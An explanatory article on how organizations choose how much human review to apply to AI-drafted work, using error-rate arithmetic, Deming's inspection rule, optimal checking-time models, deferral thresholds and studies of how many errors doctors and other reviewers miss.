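# How organizations decide how much AI error to accept in exchange for speed

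## What does it mean to accept an error rate?

Organizations use AI to draft clinical notes, computer code, letters to customers and decisions on claims. The drafts arrive within seconds or minutes, and some of them are wrong. A person can check each one before it takes effect, but checking uses up some of the time the AI saved. Every organization that works this way therefore decides, on purpose or by default, how much checking to do and how many mistakes to let through. Accepting an error rate means choosing a point on that trade-off. Laboratories, transcription services and welfare offices set limits on human error long before software could write, and their rules are still some of the clearest examples of written limits.

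An ordinary case is a cardiologist who uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a patient visit and drafts the note. The cardiologist reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, taking responsibility for everything in it. Other doctors may then act on the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by clinicians who use such a tool, reports about 30% less documentation time per outpatient visit. It also reports some odd mistakes, such as changing pantoprazole, a stomach drug, to *plantenzorg*, which is Dutch for plant care. Another draft of a cardiology note advised continuing chemotherapy after the patient had described an earlier illness.

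In a draft-and-review workflow, AI produces a draft and a person checks it before anyone uses it. Most readers would notice text about plant care in a cardiologist's draft, but a plausible wrong dose is harder to catch, especially when the cardiologist has another patient waiting.

### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 drafts and 50 of them contain an error that matters. The draft error rate, the share of drafts with such an error before anyone checks them, is 5%. For simplicity, assume each faulty draft contains only one error. Staff review 800 drafts, so review coverage, the share of drafts that a person checks, is 80%. If the errors are spread evenly, 40 are in reviewed drafts and 10 are in unreviewed ones. Reviewers find 70% of the errors in the drafts they check, which is their detection rate, so they catch 28 and miss 12. Those 12 and the 10 in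 unreviewed drafts make 22 escaped errors, meaning errors still in the work when someone uses it.

As a formula:

escaped errors = drafts × draft error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 22

If 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, and staff review 800 of the drafts and catch 70% of the errors in them, they will stop about 28 errors, or 56% of the total. Reviewing every draft with the same care would still miss about 15. This calculation assumes that staff choose which drafts to review without knowing which are risky. If they can identify the drafts most likely to contain errors, the same 800 reviews will stop more.

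The detection rate depends in turn on review depth, the time and effort a person puts into checking each output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, a page of figures from company filings that would take ninety minutes to compile by hand. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied without checking the filings and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks better if only time is measured, but has passed on two wrong figures.

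Lijo models checking as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. If κ is five minutes, one of Lijo's illustrative values, three minutes of checking finds 45% of errors, six minutes finds 70% and twelve minutes finds 91%. Real reviewers may not follow this curve, but it is plausible that the first minutes of checking find the most errors.

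An organization does not see all of its errors. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, Naito (2026) distinguishes the errors an institution observes from those that pass undetected, and points out that feedback responds only to the observed ones. In the paper's worked example, managers know of 28 errors. If reviewers tire and their detection rate drops from 70% to 50%, they correct only 20 errors, and the number that escape rises to 30. Managers who track only corrections could mistake this for an improvement in the drafts.

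### Why one percentage is not enough

The 5% in the example depends on a decision about which errors matter. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate 356 scribe drafts for errors on a severity scale from 0 to 5. Leaving out a patient's use of supplements was a 1, reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram was a 2, and wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes was a 4. About 68% of the drafts raised no concern, and 5.3% contained an error graded 4 or 5, meaning it could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The error rate for these drafts is therefore about 32% if every concern counts as an error, or 5.3% if only the potentially serious errors count.

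Some errors are also harder for a reader to spot than others. Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis drafts, affecting 18% of them. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognize what is absent. A single detection rate averages wrong words and missing words together.

A single error rate can combine errors that harm different people. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) defines the payment error rate for the US food-aid programme SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program) as the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits issued. An overpayment costs the public money, at least at first, while an underpayment leaves a household with less food. Because the rate adds the two together, two states with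 the same rate could be treating poor families quite differently. According to RFD News' *SNAP Error Rates Could Shift Costs to States*, overpayments made up more than $8.5 billion of the $10.1 billion in errors for fiscal 2025.

Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. A false alarm occurs when a checker treats correct work as wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A miss can leave a patient untreated, while a false alarm brings anxiety and an unnecessary examination. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, counts both errors equally. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would score very well on the general population.

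False alarms use up time that reviewers need for real errors. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak calculates that a monitor that flags suspicious actions by AI agents, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. A reviewer can also achieve a high detection rate just by objecting often. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared AI models as reviewers of AI answers. A model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer in the experiment but did not significantly improve accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. Of 18 correct answers that it sent back, three were wrong after revision.

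Finally, an error rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for the same work done without AI. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians judged summaries of simulated patient records and identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians. These counts are small and come from simulated records, but they show that work done without AI cannot be assumed to be free of errors. Lijo therefore measures excess escaped defects, which is the probability that finished work contains an error with the tool minus the probability without it. If unaided staff would have left errors in 22 of the 1,000 documents in the worked example, the organization has not accepted more errors by using AI, though the errors may be of a different kind. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average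 human or the best one, a choice that measurement cannot settle.

### Stated, implied and undecided limits

Some organizations write their limit down. The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), a professional body for medical transcriptionists and scribes, recommends a minimum quality score of 98 out of 100 for the documents they produce. One scoring method in AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) deducts three points for a critical error, such as a wrong drug or the wrong patient, so a single critical error fails a document of any length. The score is weighted by severity, so a minimum of 98 does not mean that 2% of notes may be wrong.

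Under federal law, states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6% will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. The rule applies whether a caseworker or a computer made the error. It also has a severity cut-off, which generally excludes errors of $58 or less from the rate for fiscal 2026 (US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Food and Nutrition Service, *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026*, 2025). Setting a limit does not guarantee that states will meet it. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to a June release (USDA, 2026).

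A precise threshold is not always based on evidence. Jarmak describes a practitioner's proposal to give an AI agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that cutoff. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and does not specify a number.

More often the limit follows from a rule about staffing or workload. In US laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The rule, as ASCT (2012) quotes it in a public comment, forbids laboratories to use that maximum as a performance target. Each screener also has a personal limit, which a supervisor sets partly by rechecking 10% of the cases that the screener called negative, according to the text on omb.report. Proposed revisions to New York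 State's standards, from the Wadsworth Center (2026), would set the ceiling at 80 gynecologic slides. Over an eight-hour day, a screener would have 4.8 minutes per slide at 100 slides and six minutes at 80. These rules limit how fast people work, and the share of abnormal slides they miss depends on that pace and on their skill.

Any fixed review budget also sets the number of errors an organization accepts. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where the number of outputs (V) times the reviewer minutes each one needs (L) must fit within the minutes available (C). In the worked example, 800 reviews at six minutes each take 80 hours. A manager who budgets 80 hours has accepted 22 escaped errors, probably without seeing that number. If the AI then produces 2,000 drafts and the budget stays the same, coverage falls to 40% and 72 errors escape, even though nobody has changed a policy.

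The remaining possibility is that nobody decides on a limit, and it is visible only in what people do. In the Davis pilot, the average share of the AI's words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with individual editing records, 14.9% were not edited. These figures are poor measures of error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors also rewrite drafts to suit billing, legal scrutiny and the habits of their specialty, and an unedited note may be a correct note that someone read with care. Still, such a wide range makes a shared standard seem unlikely. Jarmak acknowledges a similar gap in her own system of coding agents, which sends only certain judgments to a person. She has not measured its review depth or its escaped defects.

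### Four ways to buy speed

An organization that wants faster work can use a faster model, review fewer drafts, spend less time on each review, or review the work after releasing it. Each choice changes a different term of the calculation. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time in the 1,000-draft example, where 22 errors escape before any change. The figures are illustrative, and the row for shorter reviews uses Lijo's detection curve.

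| Way to buy speed | Quantity that changes | Illustrative change | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster model | Draft error rate | 5% to 7% | 31 |
| Fewer reviews | Review coverage | 80% to 40% | 36 |
| Shorter reviews | Review depth, and with it the detection rate | 6 minutes to 3; 70% to 45% | 32 |
| Later reviews | Coverage before use | 80% to zero | 50, of which reviewers later find 28 |

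A faster model can produce drafts as good as a slower one's, in which case the organization saves time without accepting more errors. But Lijo points out that the whole job can never take less time than it takes to instruct the model, wait for it and check the result. Once drafting takes seconds, checking takes most of the remaining time, so anyone who wants more speed will next consider cutting it. Whether to do so depends on the break-even error rate, the draft error rate below which checking costs more than the errors it would prevent.

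Fewer reviews can be a reasonable response to a good record. AHDI recommends checking all of a new transcriptionist's work before delivery, then reducing the share as the person meets the quality goals. Shorter reviews often cover less. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced SNAP caseworkers needed under five minutes to check a case for income errors alone, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. The income check may be excellent, but it will not find a mistake in the housing costs. In the table, halving the number of reviews saves 40 hours, as does halving their length, but shorter reviews let fewer errors through because, on Lijo's curve, reviewers find more errors in the first three minutes than in the next three.

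Later review is the easiest to misjudge because reviewers may work as hard and find as many errors as before. When turnaround times are too short for earlier review, AHDI accepts review after a clinician has authenticated the document. By then, another doctor may have read the note and acted on it. All 50 errors are in the record before review begins, and reviewers correct the 28 they find while the record is already in use. The delay hardly matters for a misspelling, but the correction to a wrong dose needs to arrive before the patient takes the drug.

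## How much checking is worth its cost?

A check is worth making when it costs less than the errors it prevents. The statistician W. Edwards Deming turned this into a rule for factories that buy parts, some of which are defective. A factory can test each part on arrival, or skip the test and repair the finished products that fail. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, shows that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to test either every part or none.

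### Deming's all-or-none rule

The rule depends on one ratio:

break-even error rate = cost of checking one item ÷ cost of one escaped error

The factory should check every item if the share of faulty items is above this rate, and none if it is below. Checking an item costs the same whether or not it is faulty. Skipping the check costs money only when the item is faulty, so the average cost per item is the share of faulty items times the cost of an escaped error. Checking a random half of the items would cost an amount halfway between checking all of them and checking none, so it is never cheaper than both.

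Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. About 0.015% were. Each test therefore cost 29.6 cents more than it saved, and with 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting $17.76 per television, almost a tenth of its manufacturing cost. The engineer in charge said the company tested every circuit because the supplier lacked the facilities for such strict tests.

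At a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500 on average, so checking saved money if more than one transaction in 2,000 had an error. Clerks made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, so the cheapest policy was to check them all.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four of the rule's assumptions. The factory deals with a single kind of part and has spares to replace the bad ones. It tests the final product before release. A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. The rule also assumes that the share of bad parts is stable over time, a condition that Deming calls statistical control.

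The assumption of a final test often doesn't hold for AI drafts. A hospital has no test that catches every note with a wrong dose, so when it decides how much to check, it has to count the harm a missed error does as well as the time needed to correct it.

The basic rule also assumes that checkers catch every error. Deming knew that this was unrealistic for office work, where a checker may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the bank's checkers find half, the break-even rate doubles to one error in 1,000.

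*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, gives a more general version. Review is worth its cost only if the probability that the output is correct is below 1 − (the error rate after review) − (review cost ÷ loss from an error). For example, if a review costs 1% of the loss and 2% of reviewed outputs are still wrong, review is worthwhile only when the output is less than 97% likely to be correct.

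Even when the rule is "check nothing," Deming thought a factory should still examine some of what arrives and chart the defects, because the rule is reliable only if the error rate used in it is accurate. He also hoped that suppliers would improve until complete inspection was unnecessary. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, examined several manufacturing cases and found that some had not reached that point after a long time and needed complete inspection indefinitely.

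### When a sample is enough

Many organizations check some of the work and let the rest through. Manufacturers do this formally through acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample from a batch and then accept or reject the whole batch. The US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing all of them would have left none to ship. NIST warns that acceptance sampling is meant for deciding what to do with a batch, not for estimating its quality.

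Deming objected that a sample helps only if batches differ. Suppose every AI-drafted letter has the same 2% chance of an error, independent of the others. Finding three errors in Monday's sample then gives no information about the rest of Monday's letters, which still have a 2% chance of error each. But if a software change makes some days much worse than others, a bad sample is evidence of a bad batch.

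Deming passes on a simple procedure from Joyce Orsini's doctoral research for work of unpredictable quality, which he describes as a state of chaos. Under this procedure, an organization inspects everything if a missed error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. Between those limits, it inspects 200 items, then accepts the rest if all 200 are clean or inspects the whole batch if any are faulty. With perfect inspection, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of revealing at least one error if 1% of the batch is faulty, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% is.

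Sampling adds little when errors are very rare. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) gives the example of a supplier that has delivered three defective parts in a million. The next batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects without any inspection. Inspecting 260 parts and finding no defects raises that chance to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9%.

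### How long should each check take?

Deming's check has a fixed cost and a fixed result, but a person reading a draft can stop after one minute or after twenty, and the chance of finding an error depends on how long they read. The best time to stop can be calculated with Lijo's model, the source of the detection curve in the previous section.

Let q be the draft error rate, and assume that each faulty draft contains one error that matters. The chance of finding it in V minutes is again 1 − e^(−V/κ), with κ the average time to find an error. An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later on, and c is larger than R. The expected cost of a draft after the AI has produced it is then:

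cost = V + q × [(chance of finding the error × R) + (chance of missing it × c)]

Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. In return it slightly raises the chance of replacing an expensive escape with a cheap repair, a gain of c − R. At the very start of a check, the expected gain per minute is q(c − R)/κ. If that is less than one minute, checking is a waste from the outset. Setting it equal to one gives the break-even error rate:

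break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

This has the same form as Deming's ratio, with the average time to find an error as the price of a check. Above the break-even rate the reviewer should continue until the gain from another minute has fallen to exactly one minute. Because the gain shrinks by the factor e^(−V/κ), that happens at:

best checking time = κ × ln(draft error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

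Lijo uses κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12.3 minutes, at a 10% draft error rate, and about 4.3 minutes at 2%. The table applies the same formula to other error rates.

| Draft error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
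|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

The last column shows that the finished work has just as many errors when the AI improves from 10% errors to 2%. A reviewer who follows the formula checks the better drafts for eight minutes less, and the shorter check misses a larger share of a smaller number of errors, so the two effects cancel exactly. A better model speeds up the work, but it reduces errors in the finished work only once its own error rate drops below 0.85%, where the reviewer stops checking altogether.

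An organization can therefore act sensibly, buy a much better AI system and see no improvement in quality. Reduced checking is also not in itself a sign of carelessness. But the exact cancellation depends on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the escape rate drifted as the model improved. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on people.

An organization can let fewer errors through by making them easier to find, for instance by linking each figure in a draft to its source. Suppose this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate falls to 0.42%, and a reviewer facing 10% errors needs 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and lets through half as many errors. When the draft error rate is already close to break-even, easier checking makes the work slower, because reviewers add checks that weren't worthwhile before.

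An organization can also use the formula to work out how many hours an escaped error must take to sort out to justify a given checking budget. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, staff spent 80 hours checking 800 drafts, and 22 errors escaped. Spreading the same 80 hours over all 1,000 drafts would let 19 through, because staff find the most errors in the first minutes of a check. Even then, 80 hours is the right amount only if an escaped error takes about four and a half hours to sort out. If it takes ten, staff should spend 8.9 minutes on every draft, or 148 hours in total. The additional 68 hours would catch about 11 more errors, which would have taken more than 100 hours to sort out.

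### Why over-trust looks like a saving

The best checking time depends on the draft error rate, which a reviewer has to estimate. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1% are. With Lijo's values, the reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Including the repairs that no longer happen, the work takes about 12 minutes less per draft.

Meanwhile, the share of drafts with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. At 600 minutes each, the additional errors add an average of 46 minutes per draft. Subtracting the 12 minutes saved leaves an average loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

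A manager who measured only time would see the 12 minutes and miss the escaped errors. Those errors may surface weeks later in another department, or a customer may find them and not report them. The correction log would also look better, as in Naito's example, because the reviewer now finds 1.5 errors per 100 drafts instead of about nine. Lijo found that AI reviewers also worked faster and did worse when given an error rate ten times too low.

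Excessive distrust does less harm than over-trust. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes checking time but also catches more errors, for a net loss of only about seven minutes per draft under the same assumptions. An organization that is unsure how accurate its AI is should therefore lean towards checking more. The direction of the over-trust result holds for any detection curve, because believing that there are fewer errors never leads a reviewer who minimizes total losses to check for longer.

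### Putting a price on the extra errors

A team that wants to know whether an AI tool is worth using may have no idea what κ is. It can still measure how much time the tool saves and how many more errors remain in the finished work, compared with the same work done without the tool. Lijo combines these in the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

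If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it breaks even when each extra error takes 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes, to deal with. The tool is worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to deal with. A tool that makes work slower but more accurate is worth using only if an error takes longer to deal with than the break-even time. A tool that is faster and no less accurate involves no trade-off.

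The over-trusting reviewer fails this test, saving 12 minutes per draft but adding 7.6 errors per 100 drafts. That trade would break even if each error lost about 160 minutes, but each one loses 600.

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% answered correctly. They saved 11.5 minutes per answer but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the break-even defect cost is about 47 minutes. It is about 49 minutes for consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview.

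On that task, the AI was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this, and that doubt seems reasonable. The figure applies to one task and one model, and a current system might not make the same mistakes. The calculation is useful because people who can't name an acceptable error rate can still debate the consequences of an error, such as whether a wrong recommendation would waste more than an hour of a client's time.

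### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

So far we have assumed that every draft is equally likely to be wrong. If the AI can indicate which drafts are doubtful, an organization can do better by applying the break-even test to each draft than by checking all of them or none.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) deals with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two records refer to the same company. Software scores each case from 0 to 1 on how likely the answer is to be yes. The organization sets two thresholds. Cases below the lower one get an automatic no, cases above the upper one get an automatic yes, and a person decides those in between.

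If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the middle band for review should be centred on 0.5. The automatic answer is wrong half the time at a score of 0.5, but only one time in 20 at 0.95. Reviewing the most doubtful cases first therefore has diminishing returns, because each further case is less likely to need correcting.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time and measured results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the system accepts wrong matches or misses right ones. With people reviewing 20% of cases, the best thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93. On scores from the company's own record-matching system, the same method gave an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing less than 3% of cases. Muric and Minton estimated this second figure because they did not have the right answers for those records. The estimate assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities and that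 reviewers never erred.

The range of predictions worth sending to an expert shifts when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) considers software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. It assigns illustrative costs of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. A prediction of "too warm" should go to review only when that chance exceeds 1 ÷ 3, or 33.3%. The software can therefore act alone when the probability of a warm day is below 1% or above about 67%, and the expert decides everything in between.

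A limit as low as 1% requires very accurate risk estimates. Yu and colleagues built an elaborate estimator from six groups of signals, and it ranked the software's errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did but led to worse decisions. It sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567 units per day, whereas a simple rule based on confidence sent 31% and cost 0.416. Ranking cases correctly is not enough if the risk estimates are wrong near the threshold.

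The reviewer must also be better than the software on the cases sent for review. In one of the river tests, the software was right on about 93% of those cases, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy would have made the results worse. The cost of review matters too, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the highest review cost at which sending ambiguous cases to people still lowers the total cost.

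Text is harder to sort this way than yes-or-no answers. A clinical note may contain dozens of statements, and a doctor could not tell from a single score for the whole note which one to doubt. Lonkar's framework attaches confidence to each fact, such as an amount or a date, and sets separate limits for the critical ones, so that thousands of correctly read words cannot offset misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. If a tool gives no indication of confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping anything. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an evaluation of AI tools for regulated firms, found that all of such a tool's output needed review, and that requiring citations and stated confidence cut the share to 49%.

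### What changes when the assumptions fail

Lijo's model allows at most one error per draft, but real drafts can have several. If a note contains 20 statements and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 9.5% of notes will contain at least one error. Each statement's error rate is below the 0.85% break-even rate, yet the whole note is worth about 12 minutes of checking. Deming made the same point about a radio with 300 parts, any of which can make it fail. If reviewers find errors independently of one another and the costs add, Lijo's formula still works with the average number of errors per draft in place of the draft error rate. However, reviewers then have to keep checking after they find the first error.

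Some errors, such as omissions, may also take longer to find than others. If finding an omission takes 20 minutes on average and nothing else changes, the break-even rate for omissions is 3.4%. An organization that considers only time would not search for omissions that occur at a rate of 3%, though it would search for wrong numbers at that rate. It would do better to make omissions easier to find, perhaps by giving the reviewer a checklist.

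Errors may share a cause. One faulty template can put the same wrong deadline into 200 letters. Catching that error once is worth far more than a single correction, because staff can then fix all 200 letters at once, and further checks for the same fault are worth much less. It therefore makes sense to check a few letters from every template carefully before sending any, instead of checking all letters equally.

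A reviewer can make the same mistake as the AI. For critical calculations, Deming recommended that two people work separately and a machine compare their answers. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times, both will be wrong on the same item about once in a million, and they will agree on the same wrong answer even less often. This works only if their errors have different causes. Two careful people can misread the same smudged digit, so Deming told both workers to stop at any figure that someone could misread and trace it to its origin. A reviewer who starts by reading the AI's answer is much less independent than Deming's second worker.

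The cost of an escape is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Baudin points out that damage to a company's reputation is most of that cost and is hard to quantify. Deming thought the loss of future customers could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. The right amount of checking depends heavily on this number. At a 2% draft error rate, with Lijo's other values, a reviewer should not check at all if an escape costs one hour, should check for 4.3 minutes if it costs ten hours, and should check for about 16 minutes if it costs a hundred. A rough estimate may be enough if all the plausible costs lead to the same decision. If they don't, a break-even rate quoted to two decimal places looks more precise than it is.

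A correct average loss can still mislead, because the model counts one loss of 6,000 minutes the same as ten losses of 600. A clinic that could not survive one catastrophic error has reason to check more than the average implies, and to set a separate limit for errors of that kind.

Finally, the calculation assumes that whoever chooses the amount of checking also loses the time when an error escapes. Lijo notes that often someone else does. Suppose a department drafts letters with a 10% error rate, and each escaped error takes up 600 minutes in total, 60 of them the department's. The department's break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, so it gains nothing by checking. It loses an average of six minutes per letter without checking, and would spend nearly 14, including the check, if it did the 12.3-minute check that is best overall. That check would reduce the average total time for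 everyone, including the department, from 60 minutes per letter to about 18.

To an outsider, this department looks like one that trusts its AI too much, because both work quickly and let many errors through. Better information about the error rate would help the over-trusting department, but the staff here already know that one letter in ten is wrong. They would start checking if they bore more of the consequences of the errors, or if someone accountable for all the consequences decided how much to check.

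## How many errors do reviewers catch?

The worked example assumes that reviewers find 70% of the errors in the drafts they check, but that figure is only an illustration. In studies, reviewers have found anywhere from about a third of the errors to more than 90%.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors then edit and send. In a simulation of this work published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled the name of a drug and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic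 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each one, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians called the drafts safe to use and 90% called them trustworthy.

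Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and left the error in. An organization that treats every edited draft as properly checked will overestimate its detection rate.

A simulation with 20 people and four errors cannot give a precise rate. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could be from 15% to 60%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow that range, but the four errors still might not be typical. The patients were fictitious, and doctors might read more carefully when a real child is ill, or less carefully at the end of a long day. Because everyone worked from AI drafts, the results do not show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes writing on their own. The simulation does show that practising doctors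 can overlook dangerous errors in drafts they have been asked to check, and that their confidence in a draft does not reliably indicate whether it is safe.

### An older and more encouraging figure

*For the record* cites a much better result, in which human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. The reduction is the combined work of two reviewers, a professional transcriptionist who corrected each note and the doctor who then reviewed and signed it.

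The software's text contained 468 clinically significant errors. The transcriptionists reduced that number by 91%, to 41. The doctors then removed about half of those, leaving 21. If the doctors had also removed 91%, only about four would have been left.

The errors that reached the doctors may have been the harder ones to spot, but some were obvious. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank, which the doctor is supposed to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

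So most of the improvement came from people whose job was to correct text. A doctor who uses an AI scribe often has no transcriptionist, so the doctors' 50% is a closer comparison than the overall 95%. The 2016 software also made different mistakes from current scribes. It confused similar-sounding words, turning "a Camry" into "an Academy", and made more than seven errors per 100 words, so anyone reading the text could see that it needed correcting. A current scribe summarizes the conversation in fluent prose, and its most common fault is leaving things out. The fall to 7.8% is good evidence that trained people can repair a bad transcript, but weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch in today's drafts.

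The errors were hard to count. Two annotators independently marked the errors in a sample of notes, and each missed about a fifth of those the other found, though most of the missed errors were minor. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did, so that they know where each one is. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### Why reviewers miss errors

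Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

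Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures have no baseline, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

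Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. The researchers varied the share of cancerous cells and told the students what it was. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

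When Epping and colleagues combined the judgments of up to seven students by majority vote, the groups missed more of the rare cells than individuals did. If each person has slightly less than a 50% chance of recognizing a cancerous cell, a majority is even less likely to recognize it. An organization would catch more errors if it acted whenever any one reviewer objected, but it would also get more false alarms. Even then, a second reviewer adds less than they would if reviewers erred independently, because rarity biases everyone in the same direction.

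Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial image-labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. The researchers mixed in other images, told people the correct answers for those, and varied how many of them showed cancerous cells. When 20% of these added images did, individuals who gave yes-or-no answers or estimated probabilities missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells they had to label. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The cases reviewers have recently seen therefore affect what they find, even when the real work stays the same.

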